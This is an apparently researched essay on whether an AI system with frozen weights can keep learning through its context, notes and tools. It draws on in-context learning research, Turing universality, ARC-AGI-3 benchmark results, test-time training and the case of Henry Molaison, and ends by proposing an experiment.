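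Whether the courier's program is frozen depends on whether we count *m* as a weight or as working memory. In a neural network, *m* could be a weight that gradient descent adjusts. It could also be a variable in the working memory of a program whose code, including the 0.5, never changes. A frozen language model could do something similar by reading the last few delivery times in its context. Tracking therefore requires memory that changes, but the weights can stay fixed. A single number is easy to store either way, but tracking a scientific field or a large company would take far more memory, and a frozen system's context and notes might not be big enough or organised well enough.

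*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as a finite part of the world it lives in, so the world is always larger than the agent, and building a bigger agent does not escape the argument. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can carry out any computation, including an agent's. In this setting, every agent is limited by its capacity, and any agent that stops learning does worse than it could have.

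This result depends heavily on the goal Lewandowski and colleagues give the agent, which they call interactivity. It rewards behaviour that becomes more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's past experience. In the experiments, they measured it by how much continued learning reduced the agent's prediction errors, compared with a baseline that stopped learning. An agent that stops learning can hardly do well on that measure. The result is weaker evidence about an agent with an ordinary job, which might not need ever more complex behaviour. Lewandowski and colleagues also treat a network's parameters as part of the agent's internal state, which a fixed rule updates, so their theory does not separate parameters from working state.

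Behdin and colleagues argue on more practical grounds that a system should keep learning if it cannot reach the best policy but still receives a trustworthy reward signal after release. Its own actions may change its surroundings, as when a recommendation system changes what its users like. The world may also change for other reasons, people may want something different from the system, and situations may arise that never came up in training.

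One of their examples is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 introduced a system that learns from the results of matching drivers with passengers. Each match moves a car, and so affects which matches are possible later. Behdin and colleagues report that the system brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Another example is Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect users' reactions and train a new version every hour and a half to two hours. They reported that it showed 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures do not separate the benefit of updating frequently from the benefit of simply training on users' reactions.

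Cursor Tab also shows that continual learning can closely resemble a succession of frozen systems. Each version appears to run unchanged until the next replaces it. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning in the formal sense, but they object that people usually decide when and how to retrain, while the agent might choose better from its own experience. They also accept that in-context learning could count in principle, with the context as the part that changes. They say it is an open question whether a finite context is enough for an agent to explore and to work out which past actions led to a later reward.

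### Recent statements

Several prominent people have called continual learning the missing piece of general intelligence. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that language models' lack of it was a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve in the next few years. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him on Patel's podcast months later. Others thought the problem was real but easier to solve. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence it was not as difficult as it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In June 2026, Behdin and colleagues still described training a system and then freezing it as the normal practice in reinforcement learning.

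Sutton continues to promote the big world hypothesis. In a talk at MIT, reported in the blog post *Sutton's Big World Hypothesis*, he described it as the idea that the world is always larger and more complex than any dataset people can collect. This differs a little from the version about the agent's size, because a larger model would not make up for experience missing from its training data. He also helped organise a workshop on the subject in Montreal in August 2026. Levandowski, D'Eramo and colleagues (2026), in *"RL in Big Worlds" Workshop @RLC2026*, hoped to make it possible one day for systems to learn during use.

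Some of this disagreement is again about the word "learning", which the magazine Transformer uses only for changes to a model's weights. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, gave the magazine a more informative test. He said a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb new information without overwriting old memories. A system could do the first two with or without changing its weights. The third is hardest for systems that change their weights. A model with fixed weights that adds notes to a file overwrites nothing, though it still has to find the right note when it needs it.

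## The view that a fixed system can be generally intelligent

A rule can stay the same while its answers improve with experience. People who think a general intelligence could be a fixed system start from this fact, and a formula by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows it in miniature. If something has succeeded *k* times in *n* trials, Laplace's rule puts the probability that it will succeed next time at

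(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

A repairs manager who knows nothing about a plumber starts with *k* = 0 punctual visits out of *n* = 0, so she expects him to be punctual with probability 1/2. After 8 punctual visits out of 10 the rule gives 9/12, or 0.75, and after 80 out of 100 it gives about 0.79. Her expectations now fit the plumber much better, though only the two counts have changed and the formula is the same.

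Laplace's rule can learn only a rate, so if the plumber is late every Monday and punctual otherwise, it will never learn that pattern. A fixed general intelligence would need a rule that can learn almost anything.

### Fixed rules that can run or learn anything

In the 1930s Alan Turing described an imaginary computer, now known as a Turing machine, with an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a fixed table. For each internal state of the machine and each symbol on the tape, the table lists what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Turing showed that some of these machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written on the tape. A universal machine's table can be very small. The machine used in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) has 15 states and two symbols,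 so its table has 30 entries. Under one entry, if the machine is in state A and reads a 0, it writes a 0, moves right and enters state B.

If any computer program could learn the way a person does, a machine with this unchanging table could run that program and store everything it learned on the tape. So a fixed mechanism does not limit what a system can compute. But the argument depends on having such a program, as well as unlimited tape and time. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes notes that a computer could sort a list by simulating a universal Turing machine, but would probably take many orders of magnitude longer than with ordinary code.

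The computer scientist Marcus Hutter supplied the missing program, at least on paper. In 2000 he defined an ideal agent called AIXI, which receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. It considers every program that could be producing its observations, discards those that contradict its history, and trusts short programs more than long ones. It then picks the plan *π* that maximises

Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) · *V*(*q*, *π*),

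where the sum runs over the remaining programs *q*, ℓ(*q*) is the length of a program in bits, and *V*(*q*, *π*) is the total reward that the plan would earn if *q* were the true description of the world.

Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen. One is 10 bits long and predicts that pulling a lever earns a reward of 1, and the other is 13 bits long and predicts no reward. The shorter program gets 2³, or 8, times the weight, so AIXI expects a reward of about 0.89 from pulling the lever. If it pulls the lever and gets nothing, it discards the shorter program, which changes its behaviour without changing AIXI's definition.

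AIXI also avoids the problem Deutsch raises, that Bayesian updating cannot produce a new guess. Unlike the householder with the damp ceiling, it starts with every computable explanation on its list. It can therefore adapt to any computable environment, although no learner can recover from a world in which its first mistake is fatal.

AIXI cannot be computed even in principle, because no general procedure can tell which programs will ever produce an output. Hutter defined a computable version that considers only programs up to length *l* and runs each for at most *t* steps, but each decision takes time on the order of *t* · 2^*l*. For programs of just 100 bits, 2^*l* is about 10³⁰. So although AIXI shows that the idea of a fixed general learner contains no contradiction, it gives no reason to think that anyone could build one.

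### How a fixed network learns from its context

Trained networks provide better evidence because they run on real computers. Most language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention, in which each position in a text retrieves information from other positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains a simple kind of in-context learning with the sequence A B C A B. In an early layer, an attention head (one of the network's retrieval units) marks each letter with the letter before it, so the C is marked as following a B. In a later layer, an induction head at the second B retrieves information from the letter marked as following a B, which is the C, and predicts another C.

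When a letter has appeared many times, the network can pool the matches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the resulting estimate of the probability that *j* comes after *i* as the number of times *j* has followed *i* in the context, divided by the number of times *i* has appeared. If C has followed B in 8 cases out of 10, the estimate is 0.8. The weights encode a rule close to Laplace's, which the network applies to the counts in the context.

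Transformers can also learn much harder things this way. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer with 9.5 million weights on problems that resemble predicting a shopping bill when the prices of the 20 goods are hidden. The network saw a series of examples, each with 20 quantities and the total, and had to predict the total for a new set of quantities. The hidden prices were different in every problem, so the network could succeed only by working them out from the examples.

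Garg and colleagues measured error on a scale where always guessing zero scores 1. After 20 examples the network's error was 0.02, and after 40 it was 0.0006. The best possible method for this problem, least squares, reaches zero after 20. They also checked whether the network was just remembering problems from training. It had seen 32 million sets of hidden numbers, but even the closest of these would have given an error of about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 sets did about as well as the original, although the closest of those would have given an error of about 0.5.

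With separate training, the same design learned other kinds of rule, including decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions that lead to an answer. After 100 examples of an unfamiliar tree, the transformer's error was 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard program for the task. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when Garg and colleagues built in the fact that only the signs of the inputs mattered. The comparison favours the transformer, which had been trained on millions of trees of the same type, but its weights were fixed during the test, and it learned trees it had never seen.

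The network did not handle every change well. When Garg and colleagues made the inputs three times as large as in training, the network's error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58. Least squares works equally well whatever the size of the inputs, so the network had learned something less general.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed an explanation of how such networks work. They proved that one layer of simplified attention can do exactly what one step of gradient descent would do. Suppose the hidden rule is *y* = *w* · *x*, and the context gives two examples, *x* = 1 with *y* = 2, and *x* = 2 with *y* = 4. The network must predict *y* for *x* = 3.

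- Gradient descent starts with *w* = 0 and changes *w* by the step size times the average of *x* · *y*. With a step size of 0.4, that is 0.4 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/2 = 2. The prediction for *x* = 3 is then 2 × 3 = 6.
- Attention multiplies the new *x* by each earlier *x*, which gives 3 and 6, and uses the results to weight the earlier answers: 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Scaling by 0.4/2 gives 6.

The answers match because both methods multiply the same numbers in a different order. Gradient descent changes *w* and then uses it to make the prediction, while attention computes the same prediction directly from the examples without storing a new *w*.

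Because a proof that such weights exist does not show that training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues also trained networks. The weights of a trained single-layer network matched their construction after a simple rescaling, and a network with weights halfway between the two performed identically. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, because they also learned to transform the inputs in a way that speeds up gradient descent. They acknowledge that they studied small networks and simple problems, and that gradient descent may be one of many mechanisms behind in-context learning.

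### What later work upheld and corrected

Theoretical work supports the claim that a transformer's weights can encode a learning algorithm. For example, *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) showed how to construct transformers that perform least squares and ridge regression, a variant that copes better with noise. Researchers agree less about which algorithm trained networks use. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argued that they use a faster method than gradient descent, based on both the slope of the error and how that slope changes. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that in-context learning behaves both like gradient descent and like a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answers of the most similar examples.

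Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, pointed out that the earlier experiments trained networks on the same kind of problem used to test them, whereas real language models learn from ordinary text. They also noted that von Oswald's construction needs more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero. In LLaMa-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, far fewer are close to zero.

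Shen and colleagues then compared the two processes in LLaMa-7B itself. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but the model's answers changed noticeably when the same eight examples were reordered. This is good evidence against ordinary gradient descent, but weaker evidence against versions that take one example at a time, because their results depend on order. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), von Oswald's construction becomes such a version when each position in the network can draw only on earlier text, as in language models, and it may then never settle on the best solution.

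Larger models instead seem to rely mainly on attention heads that carry a compact summary of the task, such as "translate into French". *When Context Sticks* (2026) reports this finding from a comparison by Yin and Steinhardt. Induction heads may come earlier in training and help these heads to form.

This raises the question of whether a model can only recognise tasks it already knows. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that a network can either recognise known tasks or learn new ones, depending on its training. They used sequences in which each symbol depended only on the one before, according to a table of probabilities. Networks trained on few tables memorised them all and used the context to work out which one applied. This needs fewer examples than learning a new table, but the networks failed on tables they had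 not seen. Networks trained on enough tables learned to count how often each symbol followed another, like an induction head, which works for any table. With an intermediate number of tables, networks learned to count but went back to memorising as training continued.

So a fixed network can contain a real learning procedure, but good performance is not enough to show that it does. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) makes the same point about in-context regression, where a network may have learned a shortcut that works only for data like its training data. Whether or not gradient descent is the right account, the case for a frozen general system requires that training can produce a general procedure. Garg's and Gibson's experiments show this only for narrow families of problems.

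A working system would also have to learn from results, since nobody would give it the right answer to every task. Language models can improve their answers when the context contains earlier attempts with their scores. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) proved that attention can combine such attempts much as a standard reinforcement learning method does, giving more influence to those that scored well. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

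### Adding an external memory

Byrnes gave the limited length of the context as one reason why GPT-3 could not keep expanding its knowledge unless its weights changed. A model that reads at most 4,096 tokens can receive only a finite number of inputs. If it always gives the same answer to the same input, a finite list of inputs and outputs could in principle replace it. Schuurmans showed that adding an external memory removes this limit without changing the weights.

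He used Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, as the processor of a simple computer. The memory was a dictionary of names and values. In each cycle, a small program fetched the next prompt from memory, inserted any stored values the prompt referred to, and sent it to the model. The program then searched the reply for instructions to store values and carried them out.

Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each of the 15 states of the universal Turing machine. The prompt for state A, for example, asked the model for one reply if the current square held a 1 and another if it didn't. One state does the same thing whichever of the two symbols it reads, so there were 29 different prompts to check rather than 30. The model answered all 29 correctly. Because it always gave the same reply to the same prompt, this proved that the whole system could run any program, given unlimited memory.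 A year later, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) showed that a language model doesn't need the separate memory if it can write an unlimited chain of text and use that as its memory.

These results refute the claim that frozen weights limit what a system can compute, but they provide little evidence about intelligence. In Schuurmans's proof, the model only has to follow 29 rules, which a very cheap chip could also do, and the program on the tape determines what is computed. The proof doesn't show that the model could write a useful program for itself. Even the rule-following was fragile. Schuurmans had to word the prompts carefully, some other models failed, and he could not get Flan-U-PaLM to follow if-then-else instructions reliably.

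### The parts of a frozen general system

The strongest practical case for a frozen system relies on a model that has learned to learn from its context and can organise its own memory. The blog post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* sets out the case that such a system might be generally intelligent without learning the way a brain does, if its context is long enough and it manages that context well. Most of the parts are already in use, but the post's author doubts that the approach will succeed.

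| Part | What it does | What changes in use |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Supply general knowledge and the ability to learn from the context | Nothing |
| Context | Holds the task in hand | Everything, from task to task |
| Notes | Hold lasting conclusions, which the model reads at the start of each session | The model adds, corrects and deletes entries |
| Archive and retrieval | Keep full records and bring relevant passages into the context | The archive grows |
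| Tools | Search the web, send messages and run programs | The model can write new programs |
| Copies | Let one model do many tasks at once with shared notes | The number of copies |

Three techniques help the system fit its work into a limited context. Compaction replaces the record of hours of work with a summary of the decisions made and the tasks still to do. Context-Folding trains a model to handle a subtask separately and bring back only a short summary, so the model can work with a context about a tenth of the size. Folders of written skills save space because the model opens the instructions for a task only when the task comes up.

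### A year in one job

Suppose a housing association puts such a system in charge of repairs to 2,500 flats. The figures below are illustrative assumptions, except for the blog post's estimate that 128,000 tokens hold about 300 pages.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experience in a day | 40 requests × 5,000 tokens of messages, records and reasoning | 200,000 tokens |
| Experience in a year | 200,000 × 250 working days | 50 million tokens, or about 117,000 pages |
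| Space for notes | A quarter of a context of 128,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens, or 75 pages |
| Compression | 50 million ÷ 32,000 | About 1,560 to 1 |
| Notes per request | 32,000 ÷ 10,000 requests | About 3 tokens |

Three tokens is only two or three words, but most repairs contain nothing new for the system to learn. If only 500 of the 10,000 requests are instructive, it can spend 64 tokens, about 50 words, on each. With a context of a million tokens and a quarter of it reserved for notes, the compression would be 200 to 1. The archive can keep all 50 million tokens, since text takes up little disk space, but the system needs the right query to find anything in it.

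In January the system has a great deal of information about plumbing and tenancy law but none about these flats. It reads a file of instructions from the association, looks up the manual for the boilers, and starts recording how often each contractor arrives on time. In March a tenant in flat 31 reports a damp wall. The system searches the archive, finds two similar reports from flats directly below, and concludes that a shared pipe is leaking. It records the case and a general rule to check the flats above and below before sending anyone to a damp wall.

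By July the notes have filled their space. The system merges entries, deletes the ones it has never used, and moves the instructions for rare jobs into separate files. In September the association replaces some boilers with a heat pump that was released after the model's training ended. The system reads the manual in its context, handles the first few faults slowly, and writes a short guide. When the association takes over another estate, a second copy of the model starts work there with the same notes, including the information about the contractors.

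By December the system is much better at the job than it was in January. Its weights are identical, so if someone deleted the notes and the archive, it would be no better at it than it was in January.

### Where the system would fail

Some skills are hard to write down. An experienced repairs manager can often tell from a tenant's message whether "a bit of a drip" means a minor leak or a ceiling about to collapse. She might not be able to explain how she knows, and the system might not be able to either. It could keep 50 old messages with their outcomes and learn from them in its context, but they would take up space it needs for everything else. Byrnes's bicycle repairer can use such knowledge without having to search for it.

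Errors can also build up in the notes. If the system rewrites its notes once a month and garbles 2% of the entries each time, 0.98¹², or 78%, of the original entries are intact after a year. If it rewrites them every week, 36% are intact after 50 rewritings. Czégel and colleagues found a similar limit in their simulated brain, where populations of patterns stopped improving once copying became too noisy. The system can limit these errors by linking each note to the original record and checking the note against it from time to time.

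A false note does more damage when the system acts on it. If the notes wrongly list a contractor as unreliable, the system stops hiring him and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. A person can make the same mistake, but every copy of the system that reads the notes makes it at once.

The most serious doubt is whether a fixed model can learn ideas that its weights cannot represent. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, while changes to the weights could form new ones. Gibson's memorising networks are a small example, because they treat any sequence from an unfamiliar table, however long, as coming from one of the tables they memorised. A page of notes on how heat moves through a building might not help a model much if it had no good way to represent the subject.

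The universality results show that this limit is not absolute. The system could write a program that simulates the flow of heat, run it as a tool and read the answers, even if it could not follow the reasoning in its activations. But writing the right program may require the understanding it lacks. The system would also think about heat only when it remembered to run the program, whereas a person who has absorbed the idea notices the cold corner of a room without trying.

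### Whether a fixed core with a growing memory is static

The repairs system is frozen by the definition used here, but someone who watched only its behaviour would see it learn all year. Whether to call it static depends on what one includes in it. Laplace's formula, for example, is static, but a manager who uses it and keeps count is not, because the count changes.

Even the line between weights and working state is less sharp than it looks. Von Oswald and colleagues built on earlier work showing that a simplified form of attention is equivalent to a network with "fast weights", temporary weights that the network sets as it reads. By that description, a frozen language model changes some of its weights with every word and loses the changes when the context ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a Google design called Hope that fills the gap between fast and frozen weights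 with parts that update at several different speeds.

A frozen system could also stop being strictly frozen through its own actions. The repairs system might train a small neural network on its archive to judge which leaks are urgent, and then use it as a tool. The core model's weights would still be fixed, but the whole system would now store some of what it had learned in new weights, including a skill that nobody could put into words. To stay strictly frozen, the system would have to do without such tools, and it is hard to see why its owners would want that if the tools worked well.

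## How much a frozen system can learn

The repairs system that learned all year with fixed weights was imaginary, and most tests of real models cover much shorter periods. The best evidence is about things people learn in about ten minutes. There is less evidence about hours of work and very little about months, the timescale on which Byrnes's doubts about a frozen system matter most.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

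In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small computer games without instructions. At each step the player sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and has to find out which shapes are objects, what the actions do and how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on the test, divides this work into exploration (learning how a game works and what its goal is) and execution (carrying out a plan). The player's action count includes both, so it measures how much experience the player needed.

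The score for a level is the number of actions a good human player needed, divided by the number the model needed, and then squared. If the human needed 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and a model that needs 100 scores 1%. Thinking between actions doesn't lower the score, and using fewer actions than the human earns no extra credit. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human standard is the second-best of ten first-time players, so an ordinary person would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games.

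ARC Prize takes its official scores from games that it does not publish. With a simple harness meant to treat all companies' models alike, these scores rose quickly during 2026:

| Released or tested | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | About 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

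The last figure comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a short news article and a weaker source than ARC Prize's own pages.

These models learned the games with fixed weights. In its best conditions, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. So a frozen system can work out the rules of something new with as little practice as a person needs, at least when it is small. But the improvement between March and November came from new models with new weights. What a frozen system can learn in use depends heavily on its training.

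Some of that preparation may have been practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Gibson's memorising networks similarly recognised the tables they knew and failed on new ones. Ning's results are consistent with practice on similar games, but they cannot show what data Anthropic used.

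### What a model keeps between turns

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% was puzzling because ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the test that uses static puzzles instead of games. OpenAI found that part of the reason was the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

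OpenAI then kept the reasoning and compacted long records instead of cutting off their beginnings. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much as before. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair because OpenAI had not developed them for the test and offered them to all its customers. He ruled out harnesses that were built to solve the test or contained knowledge of its format.

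ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines by what they keep. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on both, with different amounts of reasoning before each action:

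| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter but helped a great deal with the Standard harness, apart from the odd result at low effort. This is probably for the reason OpenAI gave for the earlier model, that a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to spend effort recovering it. The Standard runs also cost more at every level of effort.

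At maximum effort, the gap is 36 points with the same weights, so the memory around a frozen model can matter as much as a new generation of model. ARC Prize cannot see inside the state that the Provider Adapter preserves, so nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly which information the notes lacked.

The gap may exist because notes are a poor substitute for thoughts, since a model cannot predict which of its guesses it will need later. Or the models may have had too little training in working from notes, since OpenAI trains them with their earlier reasoning in view. Later results give some support to the second explanation, because the gap varies more between models than it should if notes inevitably lost important information. Faisal puts Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% with its provider's adapter and 49.8% on the Standard harness, a gap of about 48 points, and GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% and 70.3%, a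 gap of about 30. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 81.2% on the Standard harness, and ARC Prize lists it at 97.7%, apparently with an adapter, so its gap is only about 17 points.

This matters more to the case for a frozen general system than the headline scores do. A model can keep all its reasoning about one game in context, but not all its reasoning about a year of work. For that it would depend on notes and summaries, and notes worked less well here.

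### Keeping knowledge in records and programs

A frozen model can also use a full log of what it has seen and done. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a harness that saves this log and lets the agent search it by writing code. The reference agents for ARC-AGI-3 saw only the last three to five states of the board. On the public games, with a limit of 500 actions, *PRO-LONG* came within two to four points of the strongest earlier harness and used between a sixth and a quarter of the tokens.

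When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in this harness, the model built its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find paths, then added the rules of combat, then modelled the patrols. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. Astra had stored a skill as working code, so neither its weights nor its context had to hold all of it. The heating example, in which a frozen model simulates what it cannot represent, is therefore realistic for a small, regular world.

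Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness called Schema around the same idea. The model writes the rules of the game as a program, tests the program against the record of play, and plans inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol now has three very different scores on the public games with the same weights:

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
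| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, long records compacted | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

The last score somewhat overstates the model's ability. Zeng and colleagues reported it themselves, and they reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of a game. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known environment with a harness hand-built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In that case, the people who built the harness had done the learning. With Schema, the model has to discover each game's rules for itself, so its score is better evidence, but a test on unpublished games would be more convincing.

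### From minutes to months

ARC Prize's human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize cites this narrow scope as a reason for not claiming that Astra is a general intelligence. The model's notes last for only one environment, so the scores don't measure whether playing many games would make a new one easier for a model.

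METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures performance on longer tasks, mostly in software. It times skilled people on each task, then estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For the best recent models, the time horizon is hours long. A model with frozen weights can therefore carry a plan through many steps, notice mistakes and use what it found out at the start of a task to finish it.

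A time horizon does not measure accumulated experience. Each task begins afresh, so a model would start its hundredth ten-hour task with no more experience than it had at the first, whereas a person who did a hundred such jobs for one employer would get better at them. A ten-hour task is also only half a percent of a 2,000-hour working year, and a model may succeed at it by using knowledge from its training while learning very little during the task.

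Months of work are also harder for other reasons. In a game, a false belief usually shows up within a few moves, when a door does not open or a block does not slide. The wrong sealant might take a year to fail, and by then the repairs system would have recorded it as a success and used it in dozens of flats. Later lessons also depend on earlier ones, as they did for the bicycle repairer, so a gap in the notes from January can make a lesson in June impossible to learn.

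### Changing the weights during use

Test-time training changes a model's weights to suit the problem it is solving. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of pictures, before and after the same transformation, and the model has to apply that transformation to a new picture. With three pairs, a program can hide each answer in turn to make three practice problems. Rotating and reflecting the pictures gives eight versions of each problem, or 24 in total, and swapping the colours gives many more. The program trains the model briefly on these, records its answer to the original puzzle, and can then restore the original weights.

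Top entries in the 2025 ARC Prize contest worked this way, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes. Faisal gives the winning score as 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026, and credits the 2026 progress partly to adaptation during the test. These entries had to run offline on limited hardware, so they used fairly small models. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 without changing its weights, though on a different set of puzzles. Test-time training therefore seems to help a small model do what a much larger frozen one can do from its context. If the system resets its weights after every puzzle, the method causes no forgetting between puzzles but, like a context, it also accumulates nothing from one puzzle to the next.

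A system that keeps its changes can forget what it learned earlier. The same weights affect many answers, so training a model to remember that the valve in flat 31 sticks can slightly alter its answers about other valves or unrelated subjects. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran into this problem in 2025 when they tested a method called SEAL. Their model read a passage, wrote study material based on it, such as a list of implications, and then trained on that material. Afterwards it could answer more questions about the passage without seeing it. But as it trained on one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

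SEAL's main gain is also hard to compare with the gain from notes, because a frozen model that had saved the passage could just look it up. Training has the advantage when the model must use many passages at once, or when it would fail to identify a passage as relevant. A test of single facts mostly doesn't measure this advantage.

Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, or by putting new knowledge in a small set of added weights and leaving the rest unchanged. Google's Titans and Hope designs build a similar separation into the network, so that some parts change quickly to take in new material while the rest preserve earlier learning. A good test of these designs would measure how much the changing parts add to a model that already has good notes and a searchable archive. Most of the reported gains, including those of the self-editing models on mathematics,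 were measured against a model that had neither.

### What Henry Molaison could still learn

The often-cited case of Henry Molaison comes closer to a frozen mind than most human cases. In 1953, when Molaison was 27, the American surgeon William Scoville treated his severe epilepsy by removing the inner parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. The operation reduced his seizures, but he could no longer form new lasting memories of facts and events. He might greet someone as a stranger a few minutes after talking with them.

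Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that Molaison's IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 in 1955. The small rise may reflect fewer seizures. He could also hold something in mind for as long as he attended to it. Milner once asked him to remember the number 584, and he still remembered it 15 minutes later because he had kept working through a scheme of sums that led back to the digits. Soon after she changed the subject, he forgot both the number and the task.

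A person can reason normally while unable to remember yesterday, which supports the claim that thinking and lasting memory are partly separate. But an intelligence test takes an hour or two and mostly draws on skills the person already has. Neither Molaison's score nor a model's time horizon shows much about the ability to build on months of experience, and in daily life Molaison depended on other people's care.

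His brain was not frozen either. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which most people find very awkward at first. He improved steadily over three days, although he did not remember having done the task before. He later drew an accurate floor plan of a house he had moved into after the operation, and he learned a few facts about people who had become famous since. He had lost one system for making lasting changes quickly, but the connections in the rest of his brain evidently kept changing.

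A frozen language model with notes has nearly the opposite difficulty. It can record on Monday that it met a contractor and read the note on Tuesday, which Molaison could not do unaided. But Molaison got better at the mirror task through practice, without anyone putting the skill into words, and the model cannot learn this way. We therefore cannot infer from his case whether a mind could manage with no lasting change in its connections.

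### An experiment that could decide the matter

The clearest test would give identical copies of one model the same work for six months and let only some of them update their weights. The subject would have to be new to the model, and each month's problems would have to depend on ideas from the months before. It could be a programming language designed for the test, with a growing body of software.

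| | Weights fixed | Weights updated every night |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting notes | Begins every day afresh | Keeps only what training puts into the weights |
| Notes, archive and tools | The frozen general system | Can use every kind of memory |

All four arrangements should have the same budget. The frozen systems could use the share that the updating systems use for training to reread their archives and improve their notes. Each arrangement would need several copies, because one false note in the first week could spoil a whole run.

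Every month, the experimenters would set new problems that need the latest ideas. To check for forgetting, they would also set problems from the first month and some ordinary tasks from outside the subject. Graders should not know which system wrote an answer.

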